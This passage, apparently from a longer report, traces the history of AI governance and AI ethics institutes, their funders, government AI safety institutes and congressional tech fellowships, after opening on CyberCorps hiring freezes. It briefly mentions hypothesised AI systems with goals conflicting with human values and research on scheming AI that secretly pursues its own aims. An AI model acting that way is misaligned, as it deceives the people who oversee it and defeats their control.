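Hiring freezes across the government left many graduates stranded. CISA's cuts alone would not have done so, because it had hired only 135 of them. Hundreds of scholars used to meet dozens of agencies at a fair in Washington every January, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that the organisers cancelled the fair and that its replacement, planned for October 2025, never took place. Agencies withdrew offers of jobs and internships. In July an official email urged students to "Get creative in your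 search!", and at one September fair some of the agencies had nothing to offer.

More than 200 students sought a remedy together. The United States had an estimated 500,000 open cyber jobs, but a private job would not count as service. Nick Leiserson, a former congressional aide now at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, said of the students' confidence in the government, "I don't know how you get that trust back." Mark Montgomery, who had worked on the programme's legislation, expected the administration to reverse the worst of the cuts.

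Officials made some small concessions. The personnel office planned a "mass deferment" of the deadlines for finding jobs, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. Without it, a May 2025 graduate would have run out of time in November 2026. In *Scholarship for Service (SFS) Post Grad*, CISA invited scholars to apply for full-time posts by January 2026. It also offered them internships from May. The programme paused new enrolment in autumn 2025 and resumed it in January.

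By the summer of 2026 Montgomery looked partly right. The personnel office told agencies to recruit young people and technologists again (Michelle 2026, *After Workforce Cuts, Trump Administration Launches New Push To Recruit Tech*). The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). In September CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires, a quarter of the number it had lost, all awaiting security clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff.

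The scholarship, now called CyberAICorps, also covers AI. In February 2026 the National Science Foundation published its first call for universities to train people both to use AI for security and to secure AI systems.

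## AI governance, 2005 to 2021: philosophers, one large funder and a separate ethics community

AI governance grew largely out of an institute that a philosopher opened in Oxford, initially for three years. Cyber policy had grown up around defence agencies that were already hiring technicians, and climate policy around the weather services, but AI governance had no such employer. In 2005 few computer scientists expected machines to rival people soon, and officials had little reason to ask what should happen if machines did.

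Five institutes provided many of the field's first full-time jobs.

| Institute | Opened | Founders or first leaders, and their background | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom, philosophy | Part of James Martin's gift to Oxford |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, philosophy; Martin Rees, astronomy; Jaan Tallinn, software | No long-term funding at launch |
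| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price, philosophy; Zoubin Ghahramani, machine learning | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | 2017 | Allan Dafoe, political science | The Future of Humanity Institute, by then funded mainly by Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Washington | 2019 | Jason Matheny, economics and intelligence research | $55 million from Open Philanthropy |

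Over the same years, a separate community of computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists studied the harm algorithms were already causing. It had its own funders and conferences, and members of each group have accused the other of working on the wrong problems.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom wanted to study existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. According to *The misfit prodigy*, his earnest way of talking about it won over James Martin, who had made a fortune from writing and lecturing about computers. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

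Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute for most of its existence. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they took work they cared less about to pay the bills. The European Union paid for research on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities, and an insurer later gave £0.9 million for work on the insurance industry's risk models.

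AI was one of several concerns until 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety in 2011 and 2012, about five years before its largest funder first gave it money. Bostrom, FHI's founder, had therefore made AI a priority before the large funding arrived, which is evidence of founder influence.

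Bostrom also hired people who would have been hard to place in an ordinary department. Eric Drexler, the advocate of molecular nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011. In 2019 he published a critique of much AI safety research, arguing that engineers were more likely to build many separate AI services than one machine pursuing its own goals. Most staff had contracts of two or three years, and FHI offered about 30 per cent of them an extension.

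A philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*). They announced it in November 2012, before they had premises or secure funds (*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*). Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator.

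Price and Ghahramani then raised a ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust for a larger centre, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley (Ó hÉigeartaigh 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*). The new centre brought in social scientists as well as philosophers and computer scientists, and studied both short-term and long-term questions (CSER, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). The Leverhulme Trust is a general research charity with no special interest in catastrophic risk, so Cambridge now had one institute that did not depend on people already worried about extinction.

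In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Academics and company researchers who built AI met people who feared where it might lead. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research soon afterwards. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the first round of grants, most of it for a centre on AI policy and strategy.

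### From a philosophy faculty to independence

Bostrom and his colleagues came to think that a technical method for making AI safe would not be enough, since companies and governments might not use it. In 2017 Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on governance. He had studied peace between liberal states, honour and reputation as motives for war, and the role of technology in history, according to Lawfare's *Allan Dafoe*. The early team included Baobao Zhang, a political scientist who surveyed public opinion, and Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had volunteered for the most menial office tasks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reported that it had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates by 2020.

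Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, these payments were more than three times the roughly £4.4 million in gifts and contracts, excluding research grants, that Sandberg lists for FHI's first decade. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance grew after 2018.

FHI could not spend all of this money. The philosophy faculty had too few administrators to process the hiring, and from 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or fundraising. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant, which the university had already approved, into the institute's account. Sandberg adds that it was almost impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into getting on with the university.

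Dafoe's team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation. FHI stayed at Oxford and closed in April 2024 after the faculty declined to renew its remaining contracts. These outcomes suggest that the Hastings Center had good reason to stay outside universities.

### A think tank for Washington

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That was more than Hewlett had given MIT, Stanford and Berkeley combined for cyber policy. According to Open Philanthropy (2019), Luke Muehlhauser was the staff member in charge of the grant. He had published case studies of young fields two years earlier.

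Matheny, the centre's first director, had run the American intelligence services' research agency and served as an assistant director of national intelligence. His hires included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked with Dafoe's group. CSET opened in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service and promised its analysis to officials and academics (Georgetown University, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*). By May 2022 it had more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million in funding, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

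CSET was better placed than Hewlett's university grantees to get officials' attention. Its director had held a post that officials recognised as a credential, and it worked on competition with China, which they already cared about. Much of its early work concerned computer chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that a few companies make with specialised machines, so a government can count them and restrict their export.

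### A research agenda and a theory of experts

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out what the field should study. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman ability in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. AI governance meant preparing for that moment and for other high-stakes effects of AI. He divided the work into the technical landscape (what AI might do, and when), politics (how companies, governments and the public would react) and ideal governance (what institutions people should want). He named four sources of catastrophe:

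- Dictators could make their rule permanent with lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere.
- AI could push great powers into nuclear war, by rewarding whoever strikes first or by speeding up a crisis until nobody can manage it.
- Developers could build systems with superhuman abilities whose goals conflict with human values.
- Competition could force people to give up what they value, a little at a time, to keep up with rivals.

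Dafoe was a scholar of war, and his war scenario is the arms controllers' old problem of strategic stability. He said he had concentrated on extreme risks partly because he was writing for people who already gave them priority, including many in effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and it supplied much of the field's early staff and funding. Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, among others.

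To show the urgency, he cited a survey of AI researchers that he had worked on. The median answer gave about a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within ten years, and 25 per cent within twenty. He warned that the respondents had no proven skill at forecasting. Even so, progress in the 2020s has supported taking such forecasts seriously much more than dismissing them.

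Two years later, Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, explained how such research was supposed to help. On his "product model", a grant buys a written answer to a question. He guessed that about 80 per cent of the value came instead from the researchers' knowledge, contacts and reputation, and from finding and training newcomers. Suppose a young economist spends a year on a paper about chip exports that no official reads. The grant was wasted on the product model, but it still had value on Dafoe's field-building model because she now understands the chip trade and knows people in three ministries, one of whom may call her in a crisis.

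He thought any detailed plan for controlling AI written years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on the politics of the day. He pointed to the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which depended on particular people and bargains that nobody could have predicted. A government would need experts who could adapt and whom its decision-makers trusted.

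The 80 per cent was a guess, and it suited the head of a centre that depended on grants. Funders have trouble checking whether somebody has become wiser or better connected, whereas other scholars can check a paper. The argument also works only if officials eventually ask for advice, and it gives the field's leaders great power over who will be available when they do. Dafoe's list of benefits included giving authority and prestige to people with "thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks from AI". Selecting people partly for their outlook lets founders pass on their priorities directly.

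The charity 80,000 Hours helped people find these careers, and by late 2015 it had published a profile of research on AI risk. The notes to its podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* direct listeners to a 2017 essay by Flynn on AI policy careers. Flynn argued that the field had too few people who could turn vague worries into defined questions, and so could not yet absorb many researchers. He advised most people who lacked that ability to build skills and experience, for instance in government, until the field could absorb them.

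### Fairness, accountability and labour

Solon Barocas, a scholar of media and technology, and Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, started a workshop in 2014 on fairness in machine learning. Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst argued that American discrimination law would often fail to catch bias that software had learnt from past decisions. If a company has mostly promoted men, software trained on its records may rank men higher, although nobody programmed it to.

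The workshop led to an annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT, which first met in 2018. At that meeting, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but for at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, wrote about automated decisions on welfare, and Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist, about technology and race. In 2017, Kate Crawford, a media scholar, and Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee who later helped to organise a staff walkout at the company, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. Workers' rights were among its main subjects.

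Most of these people had university posts or worked in company research departments, so they needed new institutes less than Bostrom's staff did. In 2017 a group of donors including the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Hewlett announced a $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance, about half of what CSET alone received two years later. Company researchers could come into conflict with their employers. In December 2020 Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she started an independent institute with foundation money.

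### The same technology, two sets of worries

Many subjects appear on both communities' lists, but the questions about them differ.

| Subject | Question for the institutes concerned with catastrophe | Question for the ethics community |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Could a dictator use it to rule for ever? | Whom do police and welfare offices already watch, and who can appeal? |
| Companies | Will a race make laboratories careless? | Who holds companies responsible for harm, and who checks their power? |
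| Work | What happens if machines can do most jobs? | How do employers use software to hire and monitor people? |
| Computing power | Can governments control AI by controlling chips? | Who can afford it, and what does it do to the environment? |
| Governments | Could rivalry between the United States and China end in war? | Which agencies use algorithms on the public, and with what safeguards? |

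The two groups started from very different concerns, as facial recognition shows. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that the software worked badly on some people. Dafoe worried about a permanent dictatorship, which would depend on the software working well on everyone. Many ethics researchers also feared accurate surveillance, because they expected the police to use it most heavily in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

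Dafoe's group, GovAI, knew about the ethics community's concerns. Slides from a talk by Dafoe (2019) listed privacy, fairness and job losses alongside strategic stability and power shifts between states. But GovAI chose a narrower range of work. None of the ten topics it named for 2020, which included China, antitrust and a "windfall clause" (a promise by companies to share extreme profits), was about discrimination or privacy, though the list ended with "and more".

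The institutes worried about races between laboratories because caution can be a losing strategy even for companies that want to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this at FHI. In a much simpler version, two equally good laboratories compete, and each values winning at 100 and a disaster at −100. A laboratory that skips safety tests beats a careful rival 80 per cent of the time, but if it wins there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts both. Its average result is then:

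| | Rival is careful | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 50 | 12 |
| It skips tests | 64 | 35 |

Each laboratory does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them and get 35 each, when they could have had 50 each by testing. A rule requiring both to test would leave them better off, which is why people who think this way look for agreements between companies and states.

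The ethics community had less use for such models because it had actual cases of harm to study. Sociologists need evidence from people who have suffered harm, and courts need a plaintiff. Philosophers can reason about events that have never happened, as nuclear strategists do about a war with large arsenals on both sides. Each group was drawn to problems its methods could handle, much as the IPCC's physicists preferred hazards they could model.

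Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the main complaint each group has about the other. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Safety researchers with an engineering background reply that demands for justice are often too vague to build into a system. The ethics researchers' complaint about attention is stronger than their complaint about money. A minister who gives an hour to one group has an hour less for the other, but Open Philanthropy's donors came to AI because they worried about catastrophe and probably would not have spent $55 million on fairness instead.

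The meaning of "safety" became disputed. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, contrasts a 2022 White House blueprint, which counted discrimination as a safety matter, with a California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet the standard in either document and fail the one in the other. Wang cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has objected to descriptions of AI that leave out whom it affects, and asks "safety for whom?" Someone who fears extinction can answer "everyone", but that answer does not help in choosing between two smaller harms that fall on different people.

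### A community that reproduces itself

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how AI safety researchers became a community, in work published in 2024. They treated it as an epistemic community, though with a looser definition than Haas's: shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where its members make and spread their ideas, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed when it announced a talk on the research:

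1. Career advice and web forums bring people in and teach them the field's ideas.
2. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give members a reason to hurry.
3. Research papers turn moral concerns into technical problems.
4. Prize competitions offer money to newcomers who work on questions the community has chosen.

Each activity supports the others. A student who reads *Superintelligence* may find a forum, follow its career advice into an AI company, and then write papers that later students read. Similarly, Dafoe used one of FHI's early surveys to argue that his field was urgent. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that the community would keep its influence on debates about AI because its members had spread into companies, universities and policy organisations.

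The study explains how the founders' influence could outlast them, but it covers only one community, so it does not show that this one was unusually closed. Ethics researchers also had conferences, courses and shared moral commitments. Ahmed came from the ethics community, having worked at AI Now, though she had also held a fellowship at CISAC, Stanford's arms control centre. By Haas's stricter test, the institutes of 2021 were not yet an epistemic community, because few governments recognised their expertise.

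### Counting who works with whom

To compare the safety and ethics communities, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship, leaving out authors with only one paper. In the resulting network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors from the same side. Two groups of similar size would produce about 50 per cent if people chose partners at random.

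Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that a few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the groups. Most of this concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general, since the figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. The evidence that the groups are far apart is clearer. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each side were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

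Half the authors in the network used some vocabulary from each side, which means many individuals were less partisan than the headline finding suggests. The study also left out preprints, think-tank reports and forum posts, where most of the institutes' governance work appeared, so it is better evidence about the technical researchers policy people rely on than about the policy people themselves.

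Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers, including safety work from FHI, GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They took 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and various individuals. As expected, the titles and abstracts of the ethics papers focused on present injustice and those of the safety papers on anticipated risks. Both groups also wrote about opaque systems, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. For example, a company that will not let outsiders inspect its model hinders audits for both racial bias and dangerous abilities.

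### The argument over insularity

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field has come from its own members. Safety researchers interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and a long neglect of policy among the field's mistakes. *Now what?* argues that someone who recruits two people like themselves appears to do more good than by working alone, but if everyone recruits, nobody does the research.

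The debate sharpened in late 2025, when Transformer published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article about technical safety research. Funders, researchers and company staff often live in the same few cities, and some are friends or partners. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible, as with the complaints of Hewlett's grantees. The article cites researchers who compare some work on scheming AI (systems that secretly pursue their own aims) to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which enthusiasts read too much into the animals' signs.

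People in the field gave *Transformer* several defences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, found it much easier to hire people he already knew. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", so its first researchers had few referees.

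Speed is a good reason to post papers online before review, as machine learning researchers now do, but not to keep the discussion on forums where existing members decide whom to trust. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

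The criticism fits the governance institutes less well. CSET recruited from government, GovAI brought in visiting political scientists, and the Leverhulme Centre had a funder from outside the movement. In 2020 Dafoe warned against building an "isolated Island" and asked for a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking. He had in mind experts on trade, war and competition law more than the people at FAccT.

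Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research meant to reduce harm from AI should count as safety research, which would remove the border between safety and ethics. They also argue that governments should hear from experts on bias as well as experts on catastrophe. Officials could then no longer exclude a subject by definition, but they would still have to weigh a small chance of disaster against a certain injustice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer to leave the moral disagreement open and start with shared problems such as inspection. They warn against events where each side presents its own priorities and neither asks the other hard questions.

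## AI governance, 2022 to 2024: the first government employers and the fellowships that supplied them

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year governments that had employed hardly any specialists in advanced AI were competing with companies to hire them. AI governance got three public employers, in London, Washington and Brussels, between November 2023 and February 2024, whereas the atomic scientists had waited sixteen years for an agency devoted to arms control. Private funders, above all Open Philanthropy, had already paid to train many of the candidates, so people soon asked whose priorities the recruits would bring.

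### London

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and its director was Ollie Ilott, an official who had run the prime minister's domestic private office.

In the first progress report, which the UK government published that September, Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth answered that this had to change if society was to cope with the technology. Computer Weekly reported that after 11 weeks his researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. Hogarth called this an order-of-magnitude increase, which implies that the government had started with about five years. Seven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 150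 years.

Years of experience are an odd way to count staff, since 150 years could mean 15 veterans or 50 people fairly new to the work. We can't tell from the totals how many recruits came from the existing research community, but the list of former employers gives some indication. Hogarth named five: DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety groups, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25 million from 2021 to 2023, which helped support people until the government wanted to hire them, as incubation is supposed to work.

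The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its advisory board combined national security officials with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher. In October the taskforce hired Jade Leung, who had helped build GovAI at Oxford before working on governance at OpenAI. It also hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms, so the ethics community was also represented, though less heavily.

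Hogarth found it hardest to persuade leading researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Pay in the industry had soared, and the best-known laboratories also offered prestige and a chance to learn. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. The institute later advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, generous for the civil service but modest for the industry. In May 2024 the government announced a second office in San Francisco, where many of the researchers it wanted to hire lived.

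### Washington and Brussels

The United States announced its own institute during the same summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an old agency that writes technical standards. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order calling for an "AI Talent Surge" across the government. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Ethics and Public Service*, the organisers of a Stanford student fellowship hoped to contribute to the surge.

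The American institute had less to spend than the British one. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and federal rules capped most civil service salaries at $191,900. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised the White House on economic policy. In April 2024 the institute appointed Christiano its head of AI safety. He had been advising the British taskforce seven months earlier, which suggests that both governments considered few people qualified.

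The European Commission set up the EU's AI Office in early 2024 around its existing directorate for AI, whose head, Lucilla Sioli, became the office's director. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff and recruited technology specialists as contract agents on its ordinary pay scales. The office would enforce the EU's AI Act, so it needed lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as people who could test models. The British and American institutes could not compel companies to do anything, and depended on researchers whom the companies respected. Each employer's legal position therefore shaped the kind of expert it hired, much as the Pentagon's needs had shaped cyber security.

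### How much money, and whose

One forum author has tried to measure the field's growth with a dataset of 323 AI safety events between 2005 and mid-2026, including 79 grants and public budgets worth about $764 million. In this dataset, governance grants rise from about $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and public money overtakes philanthropy around 2023. Both claims are right about the direction of change, but the change is less dramatic once the large items are taken into account.

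Comparing 2018 with 2023 leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to CSET, according to its announcement. That is three times the total for 2023. If we spread the grant over its five years, at $11 million a year, governance funding more than doubles between 2020 and 2023, from $12.5 million to $29.4 million. Without the grant, it grows twelvefold. The dataset also classifies fellowships as field-building, so the governance series probably excludes most of the money for placing experts in government.

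The public figures are mostly budgets that governments announced, which are not the same as money spent.

| Public funder | Amount in the dataset | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce and institute | $159 million | £100 million announced for the taskforce, plus a later research fund |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | £59 million budget for one programme |
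| Canada's institute | $36.5 million | C$50 million over five years |
| US National Science Foundation and DARPA | $30 million | Research programmes, one of which Open Philanthropy helped to fund |
| Australia's institute | $19.7 million | A$29.9 million over four years |
| US institute | $10 million | Funding for 2024 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | €9.08 million for outside technical help |

The public commitments come to $339 million and the dataset's private grants to $415 million, so philanthropy provided more over the whole period, and public money led only among new commitments after 2023. The dataset's author also records annual totals for Open Philanthropy that exceed the sum of its listed grants, and using them would raise the private figure to about $540 million. Britain's £100 million was also meant to help the country build and adopt AI models, so not all of it counts as safety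 funding. Private money for safety sometimes went to companies. The largest early grant, $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, went to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

The author warns that government budgets and private grants differ in kind, and that recent years have more entries partly because the search was more thorough. Even so, nearly all the money up to 2020 came from philanthropists, and by 2024 several governments were providing funding.

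### How a placement fellowship works

Congress needed specialists too, but it created hardly any new posts for them. House offices had lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. Travis Moore, a former House aide, started TechCongress in late 2015 to lend technologists to Congress. In TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), he told members that Congress still recruited much as it always had.

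While recruiting for the think tank CSET in 2019, Remco Zwetsloot met people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky and that he had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a fellowship, which became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

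A placement in either programme goes through the same stages:

1. **Selection.** The programme's staff choose the fellows. Horizon asks for written answers, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress wants people with a technical background and does not look for experience of government, as TechCongress' *the Congressional innovation Fellowship* explains.
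2. **Training.** Horizon's fellows spend about ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, learning who makes policy and how to write for them. TechCongress runs an orientation in January.
3. **Matching.** TechCongress emails the fellows' biographies to offices in both chambers, and offices interview whomever they like. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* gives this about two and a half weeks. An office may make one offer at a time, without asking anyone's permission, and the fellow may refuse. Horizon's fellows approach possible hosts themselves, and nearly all find one.
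4. **Payment.** The programme pays, and the host gets the fellow free. Congressional ethics rules forbid an office to add to a TechCongress fellow's stipend.
5. **Work.** The host assigns the work. TechCongress fellows sit only in Congress, for ten or twelve months. Horizon's fellows work for a year or two in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, and can switch between them.

In 2023 Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below what companies offer because he did not want fellows who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Horizon now pays from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to Rutgers. TechCongress pays early-career fellows at a rate of $78,000 a year. Its *Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists a rate of $96,750 for mid-career fellows.

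Fellows do not always get the work they expected. *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a column about TechCongress, describes Victoria Houed, who hoped to work on consumer protection when she applied in 2019 but ended up working in the office of the Speaker of the House.

More than two-thirds of TechCongress fellows stay in the public sector, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. Others went to companies, including one whom Moore mentions in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* as a security chief for Google's Chrome browser. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every Horizon fellow who had finished by the time it was written had stayed in "policy and public service roles". This does not show that Horizon did better than TechCongress, because policy roles can include think tanks and the early groups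 were small.

### The Politico dispute

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report in Fortune. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was preparing AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, also had an Open Philanthropy fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

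The critics in Politico's reporting made two complaints. The first was that the fellows might help to write rules that suited OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The second was that fellows from this network would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain companies now. The ethics community had been making this second objection since before the people it worried about began working in the Senate.

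Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that he had run the project independently. Horizon took no positions on policy, he said, and refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former company employees were quite critical of the companies they had left. Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors came from across the political spectrum (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

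These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that someone in California was giving fellows instructions, but a weaker answer to concerns about selection. Even without giving instructions, a programme can send Congress people who mostly share an outlook, if those are the people who hear about it and apply. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, and a person close to it told the Examiner that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation. We would need to survey fellows' opinions before and after their placements to know how typical those fellows were.

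Horizon's finances were the weaker part of its defence. Open Philanthropy spent almost $3 million on the first class, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That grant would have covered more than four years at the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent body. TechCongress accepts no money from companies and lets no funder supply more than a quarter of its budget, so a fellow who annoys one donor does not threaten the programme. Horizon told the Chronicle in 2023 that it would have to find a wide range of funders.

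### Scientists in Congress since 1973

Outside groups had been paying for experts in Congress for fifty years. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists there since 1973, with more than 30 partner scientific and industry organisations that choose and pay their own fellows. The American Political Science Association runs a similar scheme. Both chambers restrict what such fellows may do. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist paid by a pharmaceutical company, whose services a committee may accept for a year if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

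The Senate also requires forms that disclose who pays a fellow and how much. POGO compared the forms with the two associations' lists of former fellows.

| Scheme and period | Senate placements | Filed at least one form | Filed both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, 2008–2018 | 230 | 42% | 30% |
| Political scientists, 2010–2018 | 89 | 37% | 26% |

The House did not collect such forms. POGO also found fellows working on bills that mattered to the groups paying them. The American Nuclear Society paid Benjamin Reinke $60,000 in a year when he worked for the Senate energy committee on a large energy bill. The society publicly supported the bill, which included nuclear provisions it had lobbied for. Reinke later joined the committee's staff. The society said it kept its fellows at arm's length and followed the ethics rules.

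This looks like a clearer conflict of interest than anything Politico described, because the society's members stood to gain business from the bill. Open Philanthropy would gain no business from a rule about extinction. But the House bars work that brings a sponsor "any direct or indirect benefit", and a foundation arguably benefits when it gets a policy it wants. If ethics officials read the rule that strictly, they would also have to stop a scientific society's fellow from working on research budgets. TechCongress avoids part of this problem because it has no policy aims. Horizon says it has none either, but its largest donor had strong views about AI.

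Tim Stretton of POGO told the Examiner that Horizon's arrangement was "a conflict of interest". POGO also places fellows in Congress, and it publishes their stipends and has them promise not to work on anything that benefits it. That promise would be a sensible rule for all fellows, but it would be hard to keep for one whose sponsor cares about AI in general and whose office wants advice on AI.

The House also accepts fellows only if the programme mainly benefits their education, and TechCongress describes its fellowship as primarily an educational experience. In practice, offices want the help. One fellow covered for a departed colleague until the office found a replacement, according to an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned.

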